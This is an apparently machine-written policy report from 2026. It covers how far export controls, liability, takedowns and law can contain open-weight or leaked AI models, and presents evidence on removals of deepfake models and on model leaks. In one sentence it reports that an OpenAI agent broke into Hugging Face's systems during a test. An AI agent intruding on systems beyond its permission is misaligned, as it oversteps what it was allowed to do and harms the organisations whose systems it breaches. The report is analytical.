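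Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Trade restrictions on Moonshot do not affect someone who has already downloaded Kimi K3, because that person needs nothing more from the company. But anyone who wants to run the full model still needs computing power, which someone has to sell or rent out, and Moonshot needs much more of it to train a successor. Schiffer (2026) is more sceptical about export controls in general, and argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that they can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

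Making hosts liable for harm from the models they distribute would directly affect American websites and inference providers. In the United States this would probably need new legislation, because federal law generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, and courts have not settled how this protection applies to weights. Liability could also lead hosts to remove many harmless models, because a site with more than two million repositories can't test them all and the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit is to delete anything doubtful.

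Dario Amodei raises a common objection to a US ban, that it would miss the people likely to misuse the models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* compares this objection to the slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns" and argues that safety reviews mean little if models that fail them stay available.

What can still be controlled depends on who would misuse the model. A ban might deter an American teenager who wants an easy tool, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal group abroad. It would also take tools away from defenders. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) reports that when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in its response.

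### Free speech and the industry's reply

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which are official orders that prevent publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the amendment probably does not protect weights, though it probably protects the algorithms behind a model. They still class a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

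A model's Chinese origin would not remove the First Amendment objection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive political publications from abroad. A US website ordered to delete a Chinese model could cite that case, though weights differ a good deal from a political magazine. The objection applies mainly to orders against publishing or hosting, and has little force against export controls on chips or a government's choice of what software to buy.

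The industry replied to the July reports with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter, as published by Microsoft (2026), argues that American leadership in AI depends on "a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector", not on a single frontier model. It grew from 25 signatories to more than 200, including OpenAI and Google, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*.

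Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips they run on. The benefits they claim may still be real, but showing that open weights are beneficial in general does not settle what to do about a particular model that turns out to be dangerous.

Anthropic did not sign, though it also opposed a ban. It asked for controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also favours compulsory testing for all models, wherever they come from. Testing could prevent the release of a dangerous model, but it can't help once the model's weights are public.

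### What the United States has decided since

Reuters reported that, as of 18 November 2026, the US government had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over their models. Officials were discussing a rule that would require American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The rule would affect companies with a reputation to protect, which are not the most likely to misuse the models.

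Restrictions on government purchases have gone further. In June the Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies. From 30 June 2027 the department may not buy goods or services that a listed company produced or developed, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

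*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would extend this. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would have the Defense Department ban models from ten named companies and any derivatives of those models. Neither had become law by mid-October.

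The derivatives clause would be hard to enforce. Someone can fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and not disclose which model it came from. Researchers have methods for tracing a derivative to its original model, but Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat these methods with some effort. A contractor that risks losing its government business has reason to check carefully, so the clause might work reasonably well for government suppliers, but it would not affect anyone else.

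The government did adopt a control on computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, on remote access to advanced US chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users, and sales of chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements. The aim is to stop Chinese companies getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in other countries, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

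Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases might double because of limits on chips and distillation. This fits Khawam's argument about chokepoints, but the limits mostly affect models that do not exist yet. They do not affect copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

### What European law can reach

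Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, though this may not undo a release. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

The EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the finished products built on models. Withdrawal means preventing a system already in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall means getting it back from its users or disabling it. If these definitions also apply to models, the developer of an open-weight model could comply with a withdrawal request by deleting its download page and asking hosting sites to do the same, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.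 The Commission makes these requests to the provider under Article 93, which gives it no power over a private person who has the files on a hard drive.

Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold for this: the modification uses at least one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so most people who do it would fall below the threshold.

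The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Products include software, and therefore AI. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. People can claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Companies cannot claim, even if an intruder attacks their network.

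Manufacturers, importers and, in some cases, distributors and online marketplaces can be liable. So can anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a model as a hobby would normally be exempt, but a company that builds the student's model into a paid product would not be.

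The law is less clear when a large developer gives away weights to attract customers for its paid service. A court might treat this as commercial activity. It might also decide that a licence forbidding certain uses doesn't qualify as open source.

The directive does not cover the original release of Kimi K3, which came out too early, but it may cover a product built on the model and first sold in 2027. Even then, a claimant could struggle to show a defect if the model did exactly what a malicious user asked. The directive is therefore more likely to protect people from carelessly made products than from deliberate misuse. Its deterrent effect also depends on claimants finding a defendant who can pay damages, which rules out most anonymous uploaders.

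### When a model turns out to be too dangerous

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 deals directly with models whose danger becomes clear only after release. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced it jointly with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. The framework sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models are safe enough for full release, yellow-zone models need restrictions such as staged access, and red-zone models should not be released.

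If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the framework recommends "ecosystem-level responses", which in practice would be carried out mostly by other companies. Hosting sites and companies that deploy the model would check who their users are and monitor how they use it. Researchers would trace derivatives back to the dangerous model, using hidden marks in the weights or similarities between models. Watermarks in generated text and images would help trace the output, although people can remove those as well.

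The framework does not specify who would declare that a published model had moved into the red zone, how soon the others should respond, or what would happen if they refused. It also treats responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. Z.ai's participation still matters, because the company publishes leading open-weight models and would itself have to act on the advice.

Before a release, it would be useful for the developer to list the large hosting sites and inference providers that carry its models, and agree with them on what evidence would justify removal or identity checks. If ten providers served most users of a very large model, emailing them could affect more potential misusers in a day than a new law could in a year. For a small model that runs on a home computer, the same emails would mainly slow the rate at which new people get copies.

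## Does removing harmful models from hosting sites prevent new victims?

Sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, are a good test of whether removal still helps after an irreversible release, because the models that make them are public, researchers can count them, and several large removals have happened. The removals reduced what a casual visitor can find on some of the main sites. No study has measured whether fewer people became victims as a result.

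### Models of real people before the ban

Most of the models were on Civitai, a US site for sharing image models, where uploaders could label a model as depicting a celebrity. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model with that label up to December 2024. They found 34,439, downloaded a total of 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. About 80% were adapters, small files that adjust a general image model, here to reproduce a particular person's appearance.

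They also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with very few downloads. About 2,080 variants depicted an identifiable person, and 96% of these targeted women. Fewer than 200 of the 2,080 were on Hugging Face.

These are counts of models that could produce sexual deepfakes, and not every uploader intended that use. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and explicit tags were even rarer, though Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to hide a sexual purpose. The "celebrity" category was also broad, and included one target with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

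The number of victims is harder to estimate. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) took 33,804 adapters that Civitai had marked as depicting real people and used three language models to identify those people. After discarding uncertain matches, they were left with 8,243 individuals. The true number is probably higher, because the method only recognises people with a public record.

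New models are a better guide to new victims than downloads are, and uploaders added almost 2,400 to Civitai in December 2024 alone.

### Civitai's ban

In April 2025 Civitai made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation.

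Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but it warned uploaders shortly beforehand, and users organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that by July more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face, under generic names, so searching the site for a celebrity's name would not have found them. Hugging Face alone therefore had about a tenth of the deleted models, and others probably survive elsewhere or on private computers.

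Some later figures seem to show that removal fails more often than this. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hosting sites up to May 2026 for image models advertised for purposes that the sites restrict or prohibit. Civitai had removed 997 (12%) of the 8,318 such models in one of the eight, an archive that links to copies on other sites. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined sexual models that users of the anonymous forum 4chan shared through an archive. The original host had deleted 63% of them at least once.

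Both studies started from copies that were still available, so neither percentage measures the share of deleted models that survive. Suppose a site deletes 10,000 models and users save 1,000 of them in a new archive. The site has deleted 100% of the models in the archive, yet 90% of the models it deleted are no longer public.

Wang and colleagues found 23,947 models, of which only 935 depicted real people. Civitai alone had 34,439 before the ban, but comparing the two figures doesn't show how large the fall was. Wang and colleagues searched by keyword, which misses models with disguised names, while Hawkins and colleagues could use Civitai's own label. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) now includes a May 2026 search that found more than 29,000 possibly relevant models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Many of the search terms were ordinary words, so a match does not show what a model is for.

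Hosting sites could still remove many of the surviving copies. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to just 424 accounts on Hugging Face. They recommend that hosting sites share digital fingerprints of banned files, so that a model deleted from one site is easier to recognise on another. These fingerprints would identify exact copies but not altered ones.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence on where users went. It analysed 282,154 4chan posts from June to November 2025. Mentions of models and related resources rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. However, the data begin after the ban, so they can't show whether mentions were lower before it. In July one user complained of having to make private models since the ban and of being unable to find models of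 two celebrities. One complaint is weak evidence, but it is consistent with removal having made models harder to find.

### When a deepfake site closes

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the combined effect of these events on three other sites.

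For each site, the researchers used activity in other pornographic sections to predict how active the deepfake section would have been without the two events. They then compared the prediction with actual activity through September 2025. They withheld the names of two sites to avoid sending them visitors.

| Site and section | Posts a week above prediction | Newly active contributors a week above prediction |
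|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, AI-generated images | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | no figure, as users are anonymous |

Two other sections of Site B, for celebrities and for fakes, showed no significant change. The study gives no sign that deepfake activity fell overall, but it is weaker evidence that the closure caused the increases. Activity on Site A began to rise in March, before either event. Image generators were also improving and becoming more popular, so deepfake posts could have grown faster than other pornography even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

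The size of the increase also suggests another cause. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Site A alone gained 737 a week. If people leaving MrDeepfakes accounted for that whole gain, displacement would be more than five new posts for each one lost. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier than average in its last months, but it seems more likely that most of the growth would have happened anyway.

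Bans have pushed users to other sites before. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members moved to MrDeepfakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). This example does not include a count of victims before and after the ban.

### Tools that need only one photograph

The adapters that Hawkins and colleagues studied usually needed at least 20 photographs of the target, which made celebrities the easiest people to imitate. "Nudify" apps and websites need only one photograph to produce a fake nude image, so they put almost anyone at risk.

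Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. Of these, 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of the difference comes from where researchers looked, since MrDeepfakes accepted only celebrities as targets and the 4chan board has no such rule. Even so, banning models of named people does little to protect a schoolgirl whose classmate can make a fake from one picture of her.

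*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that Apple and Google removed dozens of nudify apps from their stores after press coverage. No study has compared the number of users or victims before and after, and nudify websites remain busy. ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, counted 181 of these sites in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. It found that 52.4% of traffic to the ten most popular sites came from direct visits. Removing an app from a store or a site from search results can't stop those visits, but it may reduce the number of people who discover the tools.

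Traffic to nudify sites did not fall much, if at all, in the months after Civitai's ban and the Take It Down Act. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Traffic might have grown faster without the ban and the Act. Advertising also brought in new users, and Indicator found that Meta had run at least 9,156 ads for nudify tools since 10 September.

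Australia has had more success with individual services. In September 2025 its online safety regulator, eSafety, officially warned a British company whose three nudify services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. The company withdrew them from Australia, but eSafety says they later returned under a new owner with age checks. eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* describes a further withdrawal in 2026 that included a service with 50,000 visits a month. These figures don't measure how many Australian visitors switched to other services after the withdrawals.

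### Removing images and removing tools

The Take It Down Act deals mainly with images. In May 2025, it made publishing an intimate image of someone without their consent a federal crime in the United States, including when the image is made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps where users post content must let victims request removal. These platforms must take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

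A victim can request removal only after someone has made and published the image. Fast removal can still help her a great deal, because fewer classmates or colleagues see the image and fewer people save it. In the earlier formula, the removal duty increases q, the share of repeated harm that a policy prevents. It does little to reduce the number of new victims, except where the threat of prosecution discourages people from publishing.

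The duty is also less useful on some sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that 4chan posts disappear within days, often before a removal request could take effect, and that Site A appears to have no removal process. Their data end before the duty began, so they could not test whether it has worked.

Rules against nudify tools can prevent new victims if they close a site and its users don't find another. The Take It Down Act does not make it a crime to offer such a tool. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* found ten nudify tools present on mainstream platforms in the two weeks after the Act passed.

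Other authorities have targeted the tools themselves. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024 and has since extended the campaign to 22 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). The EU has taken steps to ban nudification tools under the AI Act, but too recently for anyone to have measured the effect. Australia's rules require services to take meaningful steps against child sexual abuse material, and the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

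Civitai's ban removed existing models and refused new uploads. Deleting a model of a particular woman limits further harm to someone who is already exposed. Refusing new uploads probably matters more for preventing new victims, because it can protect people whom nobody has yet made a model of, and surviving copies of old models do not undo that protection.

Nudify services also depend on companies that can refuse to supply them. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 nudify sites, and that 53 used Google's sign-in service. MrDeepfakes closed after losing one important supplier. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 of the harmful models they found to versions that two commercial providers run on their own servers and could withdraw immediately.

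### Do surviving copies make removal pointless?

Removing a model from hosting sites can prevent harm if casual users give up after a failed search. The usual objection is that anyone who wants a deleted model can find a copy, and this is largely true of determined users.

Suppose 1,000 people want to make a sexual deepfake, and 800 of them are casual users. If removal leads half of the casual users to give up and has no effect on the 200 determined users, it stops 40% of the people. It would prevent a smaller share of the images, because determined users make more of them. The most prolific producer in Cui and colleagues' data posted 780 items. But a casual user who targets one classmate creates a new victim, while someone who makes a hundred images of the same actress may not.

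Casual users seem to get little help from experts, at least in public. Medeiros and colleagues found answers to only 62 of the 17,702 requests for images in their 4chan data. The true number is probably higher, since their software missed some replies and had no access to private messages. Some users learned to make images instead. Of 172 named users who posted their own images, 71 started out in another role, and 40 of those 71 had contact with someone who taught others before making the switch. People who keep a username on an anonymous forum are unusually committed, so casual users probably learn less often.

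Cost is a weaker barrier. Some nudify services charge as little as six US cents an image, so deleting a free model does little to stop someone who would be satisfied with such a service. Removing models is likely to prevent more harm if the authorities act against nudify services at the same time. Otherwise many people could switch to those services, even if they have no technical skill.

Legal risk should matter most to people who are easy to identify and have a job or a place at school to lose. Medeiros and colleagues found that forum users knew about the new laws but often dismissed them. Anyone the laws had scared off would not have been on the forum to comment, so the finding is better evidence about determined users than about casual ones.

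### How to measure new victims

A before-and-after study would have to count how many people are depicted for the first time each month, rather than counting models, posts or visits. It should cover at least a year before and a year after a removal, because users may take months to find substitutes. It would also have to track the likely substitutes, including other hosting sites, nudify services and, as far as possible, private groups.

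The study would also need a comparison group, since deepfakes are becoming more common for other reasons. Researchers could compare how the number of cases in Australian schools changed after services withdrew from the country in late 2025 with how it changed in New Zealand, provided that the same services remained available there.

Existing counts of victims are too incomplete to show whether removing models prevents new cases. Medeiros and colleagues cite reported incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 known victims. That must be a small fraction of the total if nudify sites have 40 million visitors a month. Reports can also rise after a ban because publicity encourages more victims to come forward. Anonymous surveys that ask teenagers the same questions every year would partly avoid this problem, though they would miss victims who never learn that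 the images exist.

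## Is a leaked model easier to contain than a published one?

A leaked model is easier to contain than a published one while few people have copies. Once the files spread publicly, the owner can still demand that websites remove them, and reputable companies are less willing to run the model, but neither recovers the copies people already have.

### Three events called leaks

Unauthorised access means that someone uses a hosted model without permission. The weights stay where they are, so the developer can end the access by closing an account or replacing a password. But the developer can't undo what the intruders have already done. If they used the model to find flaws in a bank's software, they still know about those flaws.

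If a single party steals a model's files and keeps them, investigators can contain the theft if they find every copy before the thief shares one. The thief may also prefer to keep the files secret, because a stolen model gives a company or government a bigger advantage if its rivals don't have it. The number of holders then stays small, though the thief may be unusually dangerous.

Once leaked files circulate publicly, anyone can download them. Within days, the developer is usually in much the same position as if it had published the weights.

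### Access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026 and limited access to about 40 companies. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that they still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared but had not used the model for cyberattacks.

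The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic began an investigation and found no evidence that the intrusion had affected its core systems. VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off. There is no sign that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could reverse this leak by ending the group's access, which was not possible with the other leaks below. But a developer has to notice intruders before it can cut them off, and these went unnoticed for two weeks. A criminal group could have found many software flaws in that time.

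Criminals also steal access to hosted models and resell it. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that an investigation by Google and its security company Mandiant found some victims were billed more than $100,000 in a day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before the access ended. A sudden bill at least alerts the victim, but the developer sees no such sign when someone runs stolen weights on their own computers.

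### Files that became public

NovelAI, a service for writing stories and making pictures with AI, launched its image generator on 3 October 2022, according to Nieman Lab. The generator's files leaked three days later. By 12 November NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, was complaining to Google about people distributing the leaked model, so the model was widely copied within six weeks, and probably much sooner.

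On 30 November Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove a repository that linked to the leaked software, along with 23 copies of that repository. The company had caught the same user distributing its model once before. Users suspected that Anything V3, a popular model for drawing anime, contained parts of the leaked model. A commenter in the Hugging Face discussion *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* wrote that Anything V3's maker had received no takedown notice from Anlatan.

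Meta began offering LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. CyberScoop reported that a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, and it spread quickly. People shared the files by torrent, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server to switch off. On 20 March Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository that helped people download the model. GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories. In June a letter to Meta from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) still described the model's "unrestrained availability". In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

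In late January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day, The Decoder reports. On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed, watermarked version of an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

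Users on Hugging Face discussed whether the files should come down, and one commented in *Ethical issue(s)* that Mistral "seems to not care". Mistral had less reason than most companies to fight the leak. It had made Miqu by further training Llama 2, and in early tests Miqu performed as well as or slightly better than Mixtral, which Mistral had already published. The leak therefore probably added little risk.

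The leak that spread fastest was of source code, not model weights. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public release. The leak contained about 500,000 lines, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). Users copied it across GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

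After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic withdrew the release and sent GitHub a takedown request, which temporarily disabled about 8,100 repositories. Many were legitimate copies of material Anthropic had published intentionally. Within hours the company narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). By then a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used OpenAI's coding tool to rewrite the core of the program in another language. The rewrite, Claw-Code, was still online a month after the leak. Taking down exact copies of leaked code achieves less if someone with an AI tool can produce a working substitute overnight.

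### Theft without publication

In October 2026, intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers. The company said the intrusion affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026) specifies in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that the data included the weights of unfinished models.

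Fireworks detected the later intrusion on the day the attackers reached its development machines, and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer systems since 25 October. It replaced the stolen credentials so the attackers could not use them again, but this does not affect any weights they had already copied. There is no sign that the weights have become public, and unfinished models are probably less useful to a thief than a leading developer's best model.

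Criminal law works fastest against someone the police can identify and reach. OpenAI found a hidden recording device in a conference room on 30 September 2026, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The charge concerns intercepting conversations, and OpenAI had no indication that the engineer had taken model weights. An arrest within ten days could plausibly stop an insider who had stolen a model but not yet passed it on.

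Theft is harder to prosecute when it may benefit a foreign country. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was accused of stealing AI trade secrets to help two Chinese companies. In August 2026 a judge upheld the verdict that he had stolen the secrets but overturned his convictions for economic espionage, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026)). A US court can punish the thief but has little power to recover copies from a company in China. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) reports that in September US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" theft of trade secrets. The courts' limited reach restricts what the agencies can do about such theft.

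### What the law adds after a leak

A developer that publishes weights usually gives people permission to copy them. The owner of a leaked model has given no such permission, so it can demand removal without showing that the model is dangerous. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act encourages websites to comply, because it protects them from liability for what users upload if they promptly remove material after a valid complaint, which no judge has to review first.

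This makes removal fast but imprecise, as the Claude Code case shows. Jenkins reports that GitHub received 2,661 such notices in 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

The copyright claim might fail if someone contested it in court. US law requires a human author, and Anthropic's tool had reportedly written about 90% of its own code. Weights raise a similar doubt because a training program computes them. In its notice to GitHub, Meta simply stated that it owned the copyright in LLaMA.

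Trade-secret law protects valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, whether or not it has a human author. In extraordinary circumstances, a US court can order the seizure of property to stop a secret spreading. The law is therefore most useful against a thief who still has the only outside copy. The thief remains liable if the files become public, but the owner will struggle to enforce secrecy against thousands of strangers who have downloaded them.

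### Fewer holders or fewer visible ones?

No study has measured whether takedown notices reduced the number of new holders in any of these cases. The count of 403 repositories in the LLaMA case covers only one website, and people could still get the model by torrent. Counts for Claude Code range from the 97 repositories in Anthropic's narrowed request to the 41,500 copies on GitHub reported in a developer's blog post, *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*. According to the post, people also archived the code on decentralised services that do not respond to takedown notices. None of these figures includes people who saved the files to their own computers.

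Torrents would allow a better estimate. Anyone who joins one can see roughly how many computers are sharing the file, so researchers could compare how many new computers join each day before and after a takedown. They would have to start monitoring as soon as a leak appeared. A drop in new computers after the takedown would suggest that removing links from large websites had deterred some casual users, unless interest in the model was already fading.

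Some people avoid leaked models even without receiving a legal notice. Stanford researchers held back the weights of Alpaca, their version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, while they discussed it with Meta. Hugging Face's chief executive warned users against uploading LLaMA's weights, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. *Runaway LLaMA* argues that bad actors will use a leaked model anyway while conscientious researchers obey the rules. If so, legal risk mainly deters people who were never a danger, including some who would have studied the model's weaknesses.

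The objection is less convincing for very large models, because people who want to misuse them may depend on law-abiding companies to run them. Commercial inference providers offer Kimi K3 to anyone with an account, but a reputable provider would be unlikely to offer a model it knew to be stolen. Without a provider, people would have to find the chips themselves, so far fewer could use a leaked model than a published one, even if just as many had the files. Criminals could reduce this difference by renting chips under false names and selling access, much as they already resell stolen accounts. There is hardly any difference for models that run on a home computer.

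### Why the first hours matter

To reverse a leak, investigators have to recover every copy. If they had a 90% chance of recovering each one, independently of the others, their chance of recovering them all would be about 35% for 10 copies and 0.5% for 50. The 90% figure is invented and generous.

| Outside copies | Chance of recovering all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 12% |
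| 100 | 0.003% |

Recovering 18 of 20 copies may achieve very little if either remaining holder is willing to upload the files. It helps more if both want to keep the model to themselves.

The best time to stop a theft is before the copying finishes. Transferring 2.8 terabytes of weights, the size of Kimi K3's, takes more than six hours at one gigabit per second. A developer that limits how fast data can leave its servers, and investigates any unusually large transfer, could interrupt the theft while the thief has only part of the model. The 59.8-megabyte Claude Code file would take about half a second at the same speed. Small models and compressed versions also leave less time to react.

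A company can detect an intrusion within a day. In October 2026, security researchers got into some of Anthropic's business systems but did not reach any model weights. Anthropic said it had noticed some of the activity before the researchers reported it and shut off their access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic was slower to notice the Mythos group, which had access for two weeks.

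### Helping people who could be harmed

A developer that can't recover its model can still warn others. Notion, which makes software for organising work, learned of the Fireworks breach on 2 November, nine days after the later intrusion. It disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it held there. On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data. An earlier warning would have let Notion act sooner, though a company often needs a few days to find out who a breach affects.

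If a model's weights were stolen, many of the people to warn would never have been the developer's customers. A hospital that learns the model is good at attacking a particular program can install an update, but it can do little if it learns only that a powerful model was stolen. The developer is well placed to identify such programs because it can test its own copy of the model. It can also give other companies indicators of misuse, such as typical features of the model's output, and send hosting sites digital fingerprints of the files.

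A public warning makes more people aware that the files exist, and criminals may exploit the publicity. After the Claude Code leak, Trend Micro, a security company, warned of malicious software disguised as the leaked code. A useful warning therefore discourages people from looking for the files and explains how they can protect themselves.

The developer should also secure the next model. A stolen copy goes out of date, but a thief who can return for each new version always has a current one. Fixing the cause of a leak is harder than it sounds. Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source in February 2025 and took the files down, but leaked it again in a similar way 13 months later.

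## Does restricting the next model matter when a similar one is already out?

Restricting a new model protects people only from what it would add to the tools misusers already have. If a criminal can already download a model that writes equally good attack code, keeping a second one private leaves that criminal just as dangerous. It also deprives hospitals, researchers and small companies of a useful tool. This marginal-risk argument for open release is sound for a single model but weaker as a rule for every model, because each release becomes part of the baseline against which the next is judged.

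### How small increases add up

Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it raises the expected harm from AI misuse by no more than 5% over what existing models make possible. Five developers publish in turn, and each model only just passes the test. If the harm starts at 100, it rises to:

100 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 127.6

The five releases together add about 28%, although none adds more than 5% to the level before it. After fifteen such releases, the harm would have more than doubled. A limit of 5% above the original 100 would have stopped the second release.

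A moving baseline correctly measures the benefit of holding back one particular model, while a fixed baseline measures the effect of the whole series on the people at risk. The fixed baseline is hard to apply because the first developer uses up the entire allowance, and the next four have to hold back models that add no more than the first did. Someone would have to divide the allowance among developers, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard even for deciding when an advanced model is safe to publish. Tse and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

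The baseline risk from models already released can also fall. If software companies repair every flaw that today's models can find, those models become less useful to attackers. A new model that finds different flaws then adds more risk than comparing its test scores with theirs would suggest. A developer should therefore measure marginal risk against current defences as well as current models.

### Which tools count as existing?

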